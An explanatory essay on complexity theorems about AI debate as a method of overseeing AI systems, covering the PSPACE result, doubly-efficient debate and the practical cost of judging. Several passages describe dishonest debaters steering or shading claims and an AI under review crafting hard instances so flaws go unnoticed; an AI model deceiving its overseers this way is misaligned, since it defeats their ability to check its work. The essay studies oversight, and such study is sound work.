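# What complexity theorems about AI debate can show about real oversight

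## The debate game and the theorem that it reaches PSPACE

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems whose answers a person cannot check directly. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for competing answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* and supported it with a theorem from computational complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. The theorem is that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with modest computing power can use debate to settle every problem in a large class called PSPACE. Complexity theorists widely believe that this class contains many problems such a judge could not settle alone.

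Researchers have proved stronger theorems since. They disagree about what any of these results shows about people overseeing actual AI systems.

### Why a judge might want a debate

Most methods of training an AI system depend on someone being able to tell good work from bad. Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard that is. If a person can do the task, such as labelling a photograph, the system can learn by imitation. If a person cannot do the task but can recognise success, as with a robot doing a backflip, the system can learn from the person's scores. For other tasks, the person cannot score the attempts either, because the answer is too hard to follow or has a flaw too subtle to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the alleged flaw may be spurious, and the person may not be able to tell. The criticism then needs to be criticised in turn, and so on.

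Seven years later Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to the same difficulty. They see no fundamental barrier to AI systems exceeding human ability, and they expect supervision to get harder as the gap between system and overseer widens. They therefore plan to use AI to help human overseers supervise sufficiently powerful systems.

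In the debate game, both debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to reward whichever debater made the most useful true statement. One side's win is the other's loss. Developers would train the debaters by self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did to master Go. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate.

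The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They add that whether the claim is true in any particular setting is an empirical question.

"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice tells the judge to go to Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has nothing more to say that it thinks would change the judge's mind. The debaters do not list Bali's beaches or Alaska's summer temperatures. Alice would lose if she switched to Hawaii, because she would be conceding that Bali is better than Alaska.

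The full case for the right answer is a tree of every point, every reply to each point, and so on, and it is far too large for a person to read. A debate follows one branch of this tree. If both debaters are strong and each chooses the points that best help its side, the end of the branch is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice at Go cannot tell whether a professional's move was good, but can watch two professionals finish the game from there and count the score.

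### Problems, sizes and classes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* defines a problem as an infinite set of yes-or-no questions of one form, such as whether a given number is prime. An instance is one of those questions, such as whether 91 is prime. The size of an instance is the length of its written form. For a number, that means how many digits it has, which can be far smaller than the number itself. Sixty binary digits are enough to write a number greater than the age of the universe in seconds.

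An algorithm's worst-case running time at size n is the number of steps it takes on the hardest instance of that size. Complexity theorists compare algorithms by how this number grows with n. These comparisons are asymptotic, meaning they ignore constant factors and whatever happens below some finite size. For example, an algorithm that takes n³/1000 steps is faster than one that takes n² steps on instances smaller than size 1,000, but theorists rank it as slower because it takes more steps on every instance larger than that.

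P is the class of problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning that its worst-case running time is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input size n. Theorists treat a problem as feasible if it is in P. Testing whether two numbers share a factor is in P, and so is testing whether a number is prime, although a proof of the latter was not published until 2004. A running time of 2ⁿ is exponential. For an input of size 100, a computer that performs a billion steps a second finishes n² steps in ten millionths of a second and 2ⁿ steps in about 40 trillion years.

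NP is the class of problems whose yes-answers have proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, a logical formula might have a hundred true-or-false variables, and the problem is to decide whether any setting of them makes the formula true. Nobody knows an efficient way to find such a setting in general, but anyone who has found one can prove that the answer is yes by writing the setting down.

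PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Memory, unlike time, can be reused, so an algorithm with little memory can still work through exponentially many cases one after another. For example, it can count the primes below a large number by looping over the numbers and keeping a running total, which takes little memory. It can also decide which player can force a win from a given Go position, on a board of any size, as long as the rules cap the length of the game.

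Every problem in P is also in NP, and every problem in NP is also in PSPACE. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P. *Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of the complexity of games, calls P = PSPACE even "less likely" than P = NP, which most theorists already think is false. Any claim that debate can solve problems its judge cannot solve alone rests on the unproven assumption that PSPACE is larger than P.

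### One more statement at a time

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, H, which reads the question and any statements that follow, then outputs yes or no. The debaters have unlimited computing power. Complexity theorists call the debaters provers and the judge a verifier. The questions H can settle depend on how many statements the debaters make.

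With no statements, the judge runs H on the question q and can solve exactly the problems in P. If Alice, who argues for yes, makes one statement x, the judge runs H on q and x together. The right answer is then yes exactly when some x makes H accept, which is the definition of NP.

Now suppose Bob, who argues for no, can reply. Let q be the question of whether a given electronic circuit has an equivalent with half as many gates. Alice exhibits a smaller circuit, x. The judge cannot check that x matches the original on every input, because a circuit with n input wires has 2ⁿ possible inputs. But if the two circuits differ, Bob can name an input y on which they do, and the judge can run both circuits on y and compare the outputs. So the answer is yes exactly when there is an x such that, for every y, H accepts. Problems of this form make up the class Σ₂P, and no one has shown that it equals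 NP.

Each further statement adds another layer of the same kind, as in "Alice has a move such that, for every reply from Bob, she has a second move", and so on. The table follows one by Irving and colleagues, which also pairs each stage with a way of training AI systems.

| Statements | The answer is yes when | Class | Comparable training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | H accepts q | P | Supervised learning (copying human answers) |
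| One | there is an x such that H accepts | NP | Reinforcement learning (a human scores the output) |
| Two | there is an x such that for every y, H accepts | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| A fixed number n | n choices, alternating between Alice and Bob, end with H accepting | ΣₙP | n-round games |
| Polynomially many | the same, with the number of choices growing with the size of q | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

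Irving and colleagues write in their abstract that direct judging answers only NP questions. They are referring to the case in the second row, where a single AI system offers something and the judge checks it.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 concerns the last row. For every problem L in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which a debate with polynomially many statements gives the right answer on L, provided both debaters play optimally, meaning that each always makes the move that gives it the best chance of winning. The judge depends on L, so prime counting and Go have different judges, each an exact procedure for judging one kind of dispute.

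The proof takes only two sentences in the 2018 paper because it relies on an older theorem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Stockmeyer and Meyer showed in 1973 that every problem in PSPACE can be reduced to deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. A Boolean formula joins true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and a quantified one puts every variable under either "there is" or "for every". For example, the formula "for every a there is a b such that a or b" is true, since b can always be true. The formula "for every a there is a b such that for every c, (a or b) and c" is false, because c might be false. For each problem in PSPACE, the reduction is a polynomial-time procedure that translates any instance into a quantified Boolean formula that is true exactly when the answer to the instance is yes.

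Given that, the debate almost writes itself:

1. Translate the question q into its formula. Add dummy variables where necessary so that "there is" and "for every" alternate, which at most doubles the number of variables.
2. Go through the variables in order. Alice picks the value of each "there is" variable and Bob picks the value of each "for every" variable.
3. The judge H repeats the translation, puts in the chosen values and works out whether the formula comes out true. If it does, Alice wins, and otherwise Bob does. All of this takes polynomial time.

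If the formula is true, Alice has a first choice that works whatever Bob does next, then a second choice that works whatever he does after that, and so on, so she wins however well he plays. If it is false, Bob has choices that win however well Alice plays. The debater on the correct side therefore wins under optimal play.

A machine with a polynomial amount of memory has at most exponentially many possible states, so if it ever answers, it answers within some exponential number of steps, T. It gets from its starting state to the state that means yes in T steps exactly when there is some halfway state such that, for each half of the run, the machine gets from the start of that half to its end in T/2 steps. This condition is a "there is" followed by a "for every", so in a debate Alice names the halfway state and Bob picks the half he disputes. Repeated halving reduces T to one step after a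 polynomial number of rounds, and a single step is easy to check.

Irving and colleagues apply the same method to simulating a physical process over an exponential number of time steps, but it works only when each step is deterministic. If the steps involve chance, Alice can choose the noise so that every step looks plausible while the final outcome is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues leave open what a natural debate about such a process would look like.

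The theorem also has a converse. A machine can work out who wins any such debate under optimal play by searching the tree of possible exchanges one branch at a time, storing only the current branch. Debates of polynomial length with polynomial-time judges can therefore decide exactly the problems in PSPACE, and papers now often state the result as an equality, as *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) does.

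### Counting primes by debate

The 2018 paper's example, counting the primes up to 2²⁰ (1,048,576), shows how little the judge has to do. The correct count is 82,025, according to *Number of primes <= 2^n* in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). A judge working alone by the obvious method would test more than a million numbers. Suppose Alice claims 82,026, one too many.

The judge asks Alice how many primes lie in the lower half of the range, up to 524,288. The true count is 43,390. If she gives it, she commits herself to 82,026 − 43,390 = 38,636 primes in the upper half, which is one too many. If she says 43,391, her count for the upper half is correct, at 38,635, but her count for the lower half is wrong. Because her total is wrong, at least one of the two counts must be wrong whatever she answers. Bob, who knows the true counts, points to a half with a wrong count, and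 the judge asks Alice to split that half in the same way.

Suppose that she puts the surplus prime in the lower half every time. Some of the rounds then look like this:

| Rounds played | Numbers in dispute | Primes among them | Alice's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,048,576 | 82,025 | 82,026 |
| 1 | 1 to 524,288 | 43,390 | 43,391 |
| 2 | 1 to 262,144 | 23,000 | 23,001 |
| 10 | 1 to 1,024 | 172 | 173 |
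| 17 | 1 to 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 19 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

After 20 rounds a single number remains, and Alice has claimed that 1 is prime. The judge tests this claim, and Bob wins. Alice chooses which half will contain the error at each split, so she could have steered the dispute to any non-prime in the range. Some are harder to recognize, such as 1,022,117, whose smallest divisor apart from 1 is 1,009. She would still lose, because a correct primality test rejects that number too.

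If Alice had opened with 82,025 and split it honestly, Bob would have had to dispute a correct half in every round and would have ended at a single number that Alice had right. Her best strategy is therefore to tell the truth at the start.

The judge does 20 subtractions and one primality test. A debate over the numbers up to 2ⁿ takes n rounds, whereas the best algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite for computing the count directly takes about 2^(n/2) steps. The OEIS entry lists exact counts only up to 2⁹², but a judge could settle a dispute about the primes up to 2²⁰⁰ in 200 rounds, with one primality test on a number of about 200 binary digits. The debaters would have to know counts far beyond the end of that list, and in the theorem they do, because it places no limit on their computing power.

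### From the theorem to practice

Irving and colleagues did not present Theorem 1 as a result about people. They call the complexity arguments "analogies only" and do not expect any tractable machine-learning algorithm to achieve all of PSPACE. The analogy leads them to hope that, at least in theory, debate might be limited by the strength of the models and developers' ability to train them, rather than by the supervision. They write that whether debate works in practice is "an empirical question about practical ML systems and actual human judges", and their one experiment, on images of handwritten digits, used an image classifier as the judge. At the end of the paper they note that their theoretical model has judges who are limited but free of error, and debaters with unlimited computing power.

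In one passage they put more weight on the theorem. Discussing judges who believe whatever they want to hear, they write that the PSPACE argument indicates a threshold of judge performance, beyond which only the capacity of the models limits debate in practice. The question, as they see it, is whether humans are above the threshold. That is a claim about real judges, and Theorem 1 cannot deliver it unaided. Anyone who wants to get from the theorem to the conclusion that debate will let human judges settle questions about AI systems that they could not settle alone needs at least five further premises:

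1. A statement about growth bears on the questions that overseers will ask. Theorem 1 concerns an infinite family of instances, and overseers will ask a finite number of particular questions.
2. The hidden constants are affordable. "Polynomially many" statements and "polynomial time" fix no number of statements and no number of hours.
3. The questions are formal predicates, that is, yes-or-no properties with an exact definition for every input, so that an algorithm could in principle decide them. "Is prime" is one. Some later theorems relax this by treating the human judge as an oracle, a black box that answers questions.
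4. The judge applies the test without error. In the proof, H computes the right bit every time.
5. The debaters play near-optimally. Each of them finds the best available move, or something close to it, at every turn.

The sections that follow examine the premises in this order.

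## What a complexity class says about a question of fixed size

An overseer asks particular questions, such as whether a given program contains a back door. A complexity class describes only how the resources needed to answer grow as the questions get longer. The definitions alone do not connect that growth to the difficulty of a single question, so Premise 1 needs a further argument that does.

### The stored table

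In principle, a table could list every question in any finite set of yes-or-no questions, such as all those of up to a thousand characters, along with its answer. A program containing the table could then look up the answer to any question in the set. Because the questions have a maximum length, the running time never exceeds some constant, whatever the questions are about. Stockmeyer and Meyer (2002), in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem*, make the same point with a finite automaton, a machine whose only memory is which of finitely many states it is in. If the answers are built into its states, the machine is done as soon as it has read the question.

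A lookup table for a single question has one line. For example, the question might be whether White can force a win from the opening position in chess. A program that prints "yes" and a program that prints "no" both run in constant time, and one of them is right.

The table also lets anyone change the answers to a problem's short instances without moving the problem to another class. The proof of Theorem 1 uses the problem of deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. This problem is PSPACE-complete, which means that it is in PSPACE and every other problem in PSPACE translates into it in polynomial time. Suppose we change the answer to "no" for every formula of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols and leave the longer formulas alone. The new problem is still PSPACE-complete, even though "no" is now the correct answer for every formula that anyone could ever write down. Whenever a translation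 produces a short formula, a finite table supplies the original answer, and the translation can substitute a long formula that has the same answer.

Membership in a complexity class formally implies nothing about a single instance, or about all the instances below a given length. It also doesn't measure the work of finding the algorithm. A program that prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs in constant time, although mathematicians took more than 350 years to find out what it should print. Similarly, if overseers have a yes-or-no question, either a program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" answers it correctly, but the overseers still need to find out which.

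Sometimes the table exists. The OEIS lists the number of primes up to each power of two, as far as 2⁹², so a judge can settle a dispute about the number of primes up to 2²⁰ by reading one line, with no debate or primality test. This requires that someone has already computed the entries and that the judge trusts them.

### Chess and checkers

Chess on the ordinary board has fewer than 10⁴⁷ positions, so it is a finite problem. To give it a complexity class, theorists first have to define an infinite family of problems that contains it. In generalised chess, the board has n × n squares, each side still has one king, and the number of other pieces grows with the board. The problem is to decide whether White can force a win from a given position. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that this problem is EXPTIME-complete, and J. M. Robson proved the same of checkers on n × n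 boards in 1984. EXPTIME is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in time 2 to the power of some polynomial in the input size. Theorists have proved that EXPTIME is larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm plays perfect chess on boards of every size. Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P.

The complexity class depends on which family of games is used. Suppose that the general rules declare a draw after n⁶⁰ moves. Because n⁶⁰ is a polynomial, the problem drops into PSPACE, as Go does when its rules cap the length of the game. On the 8 × 8 board the cap is about 10⁵⁴ moves. That is more than the number of positions, and a forced win never needs more moves than there are positions, so the cap changes no answer there. The ordinary game belongs to both families and is equally hard in each.

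People have learned about the games on ordinary boards by computing on those boards. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced a proof that checkers is a draw if neither side makes a mistake. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. The proof took about 10¹⁴ calculations, one for every five million positions, spread over 18 years and as many as 200 desktop computers at a time. For chess, researchers have built complete tables for the more than 400 trillion positions with seven pieces or fewer, but nobody knows the result of perfect play from the opening position. Generalised checkers and generalised chess are complete for the same class. Nobody could have predicted from that alone which of the two ordinary games would be solved, or when.

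### Limits on growth and limits on people

A complexity class limits how effort grows with the size of a question, while a person has a fixed supply of time and attention. For this reason, alignment researchers have objected to reading Theorem 1, which models the judge as an arbitrary polynomial-time algorithm, as if P were roughly what a person can do and anything outside P were beyond a person. Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some setting of the variables makes every clause in a formula true, is NP-complete, so it is outside P if P and NP differ. Yet a person can solve any satisfiability problem with ten short clauses. Multiplying numbers is in P, but nobody can multiply a trillion of them by hand, because at one multiplication a second the job would take more than 31,000 years.

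The objection is right, and it affects both sides of the comparison that makes debate attractive. Some questions in a hard class need no debate because the judge can work them out at the size in question. Many questions that overseers cannot answer alone may also have a polynomial-time solution that is too long for them to carry out, or that nobody has written down yet. Suppose a reviewer reads 200 lines of code an hour and has to find out whether a program of a million lines ever sends a password over the network. Reading the program once would take 5,000 hours, or two and a half working years. A debate that pointed the reviewer to the right forty lines would be very useful even if the underlying problem were in P, but the contrast between P and PSPACE does not reflect that gain.

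### Huge formulas that are easy and small ones that are hard

Even for long questions, a class describes only the worst case. Satisfiability shows how far the worst case can be from the typical one. No algorithm is known to solve every formula in less than exponential time, yet engineers routinely run programs called SAT solvers on formulas with millions of variables, and the solvers often finish. According to the online introduction *Proof complexity, informally*, industries use them for hardware design and verification, scheduling, planning, and other tasks. Formulas from chip design have a structure that solvers can exploit, though researchers cannot fully explain why it helps so much.

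The same programs can fail on a small formula. For example, a formula stating that 21 pigeons sit in 20 holes, with no two sharing a hole, has 420 variables, one for each pair of pigeon and hole. A person can see at once that this is impossible. A standard solver looks for a contradiction by combining clauses two at a time, and unless it has special treatment for symmetry or counting, it can run for longer than anyone will wait. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest refutation using this rule grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A formula's difficulty therefore depends on the particular formula and the method used, and neither its length nor the problem's complexity class is a good guide to it.

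Theorists can study the typical case with Leonid Levin's 1986 theory of average-case complexity, which pairs each problem with a probability distribution over its instances. Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that worst-case and average-case difficulty are connected for at least one problem, finding the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). There is no comparable theory for the questions that AI overseers ask, because nobody has a probability distribution over them.

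The analogy between oversight and industrial formulas is weak in one respect, because a chip designer is not trying to make the solver fail. If the system under review wrote the program or argument being examined, and would gain from a flaw going unnoticed, the overseer might meet the rare hard instances far more often than by chance. In that situation the worst case deserves more weight than it gets in industry. How much more depends on how good the system is at constructing hard instances, which the complexity class does not determine.

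### Growth rates as a guide to practice

Theorists know about the stored table, but they still use growth rates to decide what is feasible, partly because of experience. Algorithms with an exponential running time tend to become impractical at modest input sizes, and faster hardware barely helps. A computer a thousand times faster lets an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps handle inputs only about 10 units longer in the same time, while an algorithm that takes n² steps can handle inputs about 32 times as long. Exceptions are easy to invent. A running time of n¹⁰⁰⁰ is polynomial but useless, and 1.001ⁿ is exponential but still below a trillion at n = 27,000. Problems that people care about seldom have running times like these, though no theorem rules them out.

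Stockmeyer and Meyer answered the objection about finite inputs for one problem. They grant that an asymptotic lower bound is only plausible evidence about inputs of reasonable size, and they wanted "to replace evidence by proof". They chose the problem of deciding which formulas are true in a logic about whole numbers and finite sets of whole numbers. One such formula is "for every finite set there is a number outside it". An algorithm for this problem exists, but its running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

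Running time alone is not a useful measure here, because a table can answer any finite set of questions quickly. They therefore counted the gates in a circuit that takes a formula as input and outputs whether it is true, including any gates needed to store a table. They proved that any circuit that gives the right answer for every formula of up to 610 symbols has more than 10¹²⁵ gates. Formulas of that length "almost fit into two Tweets", as the blog post *P=NP* (2017) puts it. They estimated that the known universe could hold no more than 10¹²⁵ protons, even if it were tightly packed with them.

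The proof works by making a short formula describe a very complicated function:

1. Consider all the yes-or-no functions on strings of about 430 bits. There are more of these functions than there are circuits with 10¹²⁶ gates, so at least one function needs a larger circuit.
2. List the functions in a fixed order. A formula of 610 symbols can state that the first function on the list with no circuit that small answers "yes" on a given string x. Only the digits that spell out x change from one formula to the next.
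3. Suppose that some circuit decides every formula of this length. Attach a converter in front of it that turns x into the matching formula, which takes at most about 2 × 10¹¹ gates. The combined circuit computes the complicated function, so it needs more than 10¹²⁶ gates. The converter accounts for almost none of them, so the original circuit must be astronomically large.

At length 614, a circuit that can make random choices and only has to be right with probability 2/3 on each formula still needs more than 10¹²⁵ gates. Stockmeyer and Meyer believe similar results can be proved for most of the exponential lower bounds in the literature. They also quote the complexity theorist Eric Allender, who wrote that inside essentially every asymptotic lower bound "there hides a concrete statement about physical reality".

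Stockmeyer and Meyer's result is a strong reply to the claim that growth rates never bear on real sizes, but it does little for debate, for two reasons. First, their proof needs a problem rich enough to describe a search through circuits of exponential size, and the polynomial memory of a PSPACE problem has no room for that search. Second, nobody has proved even an asymptotic bound that puts a PSPACE problem outside P. For unrestricted circuits, the best bounds Stockmeyer and Meyer could report for any problem in NP were about three gates per input bit, and later researchers have raised that number only slightly. Their formulas take up 3,660 bits, so a bound of that kind for an NP problem of the same length would rule out only circuits with fewer than about 11,000 gates. Stronger lower bounds for PSPACE-complete problems at the sizes an overseer meets are conjectural.

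The other reason is that their theorem is also about the worst case. A circuit with 10¹²⁵ gates must fail on some formulas, but possibly only a few. The number can't be too small, because a circuit that failed on very few formulas could be corrected by adding a small table of the right answers. This argument guarantees about 10¹²¹ hard formulas, out of more than 10¹⁰⁹⁷ strings of that length. Stockmeyer and Meyer call that an insignificant fraction and describe the true share of hard inputs as a "wide open" question.

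### The difficulty of one input

Complexity theorists have also tried to define what it means for a single input to be hard. This is difficult because a one-word program can answer any single question correctly by luck. In the 1980s, Ker-I Ko, Pekka Orponen, Uwe Schöning and Osamu Watanabe proposed a measure called instance complexity that avoids this problem. It considers only programs that never give a wrong answer on any input to a given problem, although they may reply "don't know". The instance complexity of an input x is the length of the shortest such program that answers x within a time limit, which grows with the length of the input. This excludes the program that always prints "yes", because it is wrong about other inputs.

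For any input x, a program can store x with its answer and reply "don't know" to everything else. That program is only slightly longer than x, so the instance complexity of x is never much more than the length of x. An input is hard if its instance complexity is close to the length of the program that stores its answer.

A problem is in P exactly when, for some polynomial time limit and some constant c, every input has instance complexity at most c. If the problem is in P, its polynomial-time algorithm is one program of fixed length that answers every input. Conversely, if no input has instance complexity above c, then programs of length at most c are enough to answer every input, and there are only finitely many of them. An algorithm that runs the ones that never err and returns whichever answer appears solves the problem in polynomial time. So if PSPACE is larger than P, a PSPACE-complete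 problem has inputs of arbitrarily high instance complexity under any polynomial time limit.

That is the nearest thing to a formal link between a class and individual questions. It guarantees that hard inputs exist but doesn't identify any. The measure also shifts by a constant with the choice of programming language, which matters little as inputs grow but can outweigh everything else for one short question. It comes with no practical way to calculate its value for, say, a question about a particular piece of code.

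### What "in PSPACE" implies about one question

Theorem 1 combines a guarantee of correctness with a claim of extra power, and premise 1 affects the two differently. The guarantee is that for each question q, however short, the debater on the right side has a winning strategy. Because it isn't asymptotic, the stored-table argument doesn't affect it.

For example, suppose Alice claims that the first player in checkers can at least draw, and Bob denies it. They play one game, with Alice moving first. If Alice is right and plays perfectly, she won't lose, and if she is wrong and Bob plays perfectly, he will win. The judge only needs to know the rules and follow that game, while Schaeffer's group, without a pair of perfect players, needed about 10¹⁴ calculations to establish the same fact. Comparing these two amounts of work shows that debate would extend what the judge can check on this finite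 problem, and the comparison doesn't depend on the complexity class of generalised checkers.

The claim of extra power needs more than membership in PSPACE, which only sets an upper limit on a problem's difficulty. Testing whether a number is prime is in PSPACE too, so membership gives no reason to think that a judge needs help. If the problem is PSPACE-complete, and if PSPACE is larger than P, then no polynomial-time method answers all of its instances. That is a reason to be wary of anybody who claims to have a general shortcut, more so the longer the question is and the more likely it is that an adversary chose it. It does not show that a particular question is hard or that the judge could not have answered it alone in an afternoon. Whether debate helps with that question depends on how many hours the judge would take alone and how many the debate takes.

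## Constant factors and the cost of the judge's time

In Theorem 1, the debate has polynomially many statements and the judge runs in polynomial time. Both n statements and a billion times n³ statements count as polynomially many. Later theorems replace "polynomial" with "logarithmic" or "constant", which sounds more like a limit on the judge's hours. Premise 2 is that the actual numbers of statements and steps are small enough to be practical.

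The bound O(log n) means at most some fixed number times log n once n is large, and the fixed number can be any size. The logarithm itself stays small, since the base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20 and that of a trillion is about 40. A "constant" number of questions to the judge, written O(1), means only that the number does not grow with the size of the problem. It could be one or twenty million, and both figures follow from theorems in the same paper.

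### Doubly-efficient debate

In Theorem 1 the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest debater, who argues for the right answer, might be able to win only by a brute-force search that no real system could carry out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) sets a stricter standard. The honest debater should do little more work than it would take to answer the question alone and still beat an opponent with unlimited computing power, while the judge should do far less work than either debater.

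Their model starts from a procedure M, which can be a program or a list of instructions in ordinary language. M takes T steps, some of which consult an oracle that stands for human judgement. A debater consults the oracle by predicting what people would say, while a query from the judge goes to an actual person. The post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this set-up allows tighter statements about how many human judgements a debate needs.

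Suppose first that people always give the same answer to the same question. Alice claims that M ends in yes, Bob disputes it, and the debate has three steps:

1. Alice writes out the full record of M's run, with one entry for each of the T steps.
2. Bob names one entry that he says is wrong, along with the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge checks that entry and nothing else.

If M really ends in no, Alice's record must contain a wrong entry, and Bob can find it by running M himself. If M ends in yes, Alice submits the true record and every entry passes. Each debater runs M once, which requires about T log T steps because tracking a position in the record takes log T digits. The judge asks a person at most one question, however large T is.

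The protocol depends on cross-examination, an addition to debate that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano proposed in 2020. The judge can choose which parts of the record to read, and all parties can question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. Questioning a separate copy of a language model only requires deleting the earlier messages before asking.

Without cross-examination, Brown-Cohen and colleagues fall back on the halving method from the proof of Theorem 1. The judge then has to read every halfway state that Alice names, about log T snapshots of M's whole memory. For a procedure that takes a million steps and keeps 300 pages of notes, this is about 20 snapshots, or 6,000 pages. Software could do nearly all of this reading and leave a person only one step to check.

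These theorems cover fewer cases than Theorem 1. They apply when a person could have settled the question by reading the whole record, given enough time. In one version, Alice also supplies the plan or solution, with a justification, and M is the procedure for checking it. Debate saves the judge time, which is what the reviewer with a million lines of code needed. The amount saved depends on the constant.

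### A judge whose answers vary

People disagree with each other, and the same person may answer differently on another day. Brown-Cohen and colleagues represent this by making the oracle random. Each question has some probability of the answer yes, as if a randomly chosen rater were asked. The same procedure can now end in yes on one run and no on the next, so Alice instead claims that it ends in yes with probability at least 2/3. The theory doesn't cover cases where this probability is between 1/3 and 2/3.

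The debate builds the record one entry at a time. In each of the T rounds:

1. Alice states the probability that the next entry is a 1, given the earlier entries that it depends on.
2. Each debater asks a separate copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part. If either number is random then so is the result, which means that a cheating debater cannot steer it.
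3. The next entry is 1 if this result is at most the probability that Alice stated, and 0 otherwise.
4. Bob may stop the debate and dispute the probability that Alice has just stated.

If Bob stops the debate, the judge asks many raters the disputed question and compares the share who say yes with Alice's figure. Alice wins if the two are close enough, and otherwise Bob wins. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry determines who wins.

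Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a review of studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. One instruction is to leave out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice excludes a study and claims that a rater would find such a flaw in it with probability 3/4. Bob objects, raters check the study, and Alice wins if about three quarters of them find such a flaw.

How close is close enough depends on how errors accumulate. Alice could shade every probability in her favour by an amount too small for any single check to catch, and over a million steps the shading might change the conclusion. The theorem therefore needs a condition on the procedure. Let O be the actual population of raters and O′ any other. M is K-Lipschitz at O if, for every input x and every O′,

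|P(M says yes on x with O) − P(M says yes on x with O′)| < K × (the largest gap between O and O′ on any one question).

If the chance of a yes to each question changes by at most one percentage point, the chance that M ends in yes changes by less than K percentage points.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues contrast an average with an XOR, which reports whether the number of yes answers is odd. A procedure that picks one of 1,000 people at random and reports their answer has a K of about 1, because if everyone's chance of saying yes shifts by one percentage point, so does the chance that the procedure reports yes. If the procedure instead reports the XOR of all 1,000 answers, an odd number of mistakes makes the result wrong. When each person has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of making a mistake, this happens with probability 0.43. A shift of 0.001 in each person's answers therefore shifts the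 result by 0.43, so K is above 400.

Ordinary reviews can be just as sensitive. Brown-Cohen and colleagues motivate their work with legal contracts, in which one misplaced comma can cost millions. A review procedure might ask one rater about each of 1,000 clauses and approve the contract only if all of them pass. If every rater would otherwise pass every clause, a 0.1 per cent chance of a stray objection to each clause cuts the chance of approval from 1 to 0.37. K for this procedure is close to 1,000, the number of clauses. Overseers can lower K by putting each clause to a panel and taking the majority view, since a small shift in opinion rarely overturns a verdict that most raters share.

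### What one dispute costs

For a K-Lipschitz procedure of T steps, the honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5 and does O(K²T log T) work, while the judge asks O(K²) questions. K can be as large as about T, so K² can far exceed the number of questions the procedure itself asks. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that the protocol saves work only if K grows more slowly than √T, and they call constant K the most interesting case.

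The protocol sets d to 150K, rounded up to a whole number. In a dispute, the judge collects 192 d² log 100 answers and rules against Alice if their average differs from her figure by 1/(4d) or more. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate the protocol with the same numbers. The proof, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) gave in full in an earlier version of the protocol's paper under the same title, shows where the constants come from and that the logarithm is natural. It relies on a bound: an average of N random answers misses the true probability by s or more with probability below 2e^(−s²N/3). With s = 1/(8d) and N = 192 d² log 100, the exponent is −log 100, so the probability of a miss is below 2/100, as the proof requires.

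For K = 1, d is 150 and d² is 22,500. The judge collects 192 × 22,500 × 4.605 answers, or about 19.9 million. At one minute each, that is 166 years of full-time work to settle one dispute about one step. In the caffeine example, Alice would have to be right to within a sixth of a percentage point, meaning that the share of raters who saw the flaw would have to be between 74.83 and 75.17 per cent.

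A dispute takes 19.9 million judgements, and the honest side wins the debate three times in five. Repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises the odds, but reaching 99 per cent takes about 130 debates, or about 2.6 billion judgements if every debate ends in a dispute. Asking people every question in M directly takes fewer judgements than a single dispute unless there are more than 19.9 million questions.

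These numbers come from a proof that a constant exists, and they are not lower bounds. Two simple changes make them much smaller. Hoeffding's inequality gives 2e^(−2s²N) in place of the bound above, and its exponent is six times larger, so the sample can be six times smaller. The constant 150 is also larger than the proof needs. The proof still works with d = 20K, though the margin is thinner. The honest debater arguing for yes then wins with probability at least 0.59, and a dishonest one arguing for yes wins with probability at most 0.44. The table compares the published formula with this tighter version.

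| K | Answers per dispute, published constants | Answers per dispute, tighter constants |
|---|---|---|
| 1/150 or less | 884 | 147 |
| 1 | 19.9 million | 59,000 |
| 10 | 2 billion | 5.9 million |
| 100 | 199 billion | 590 million |

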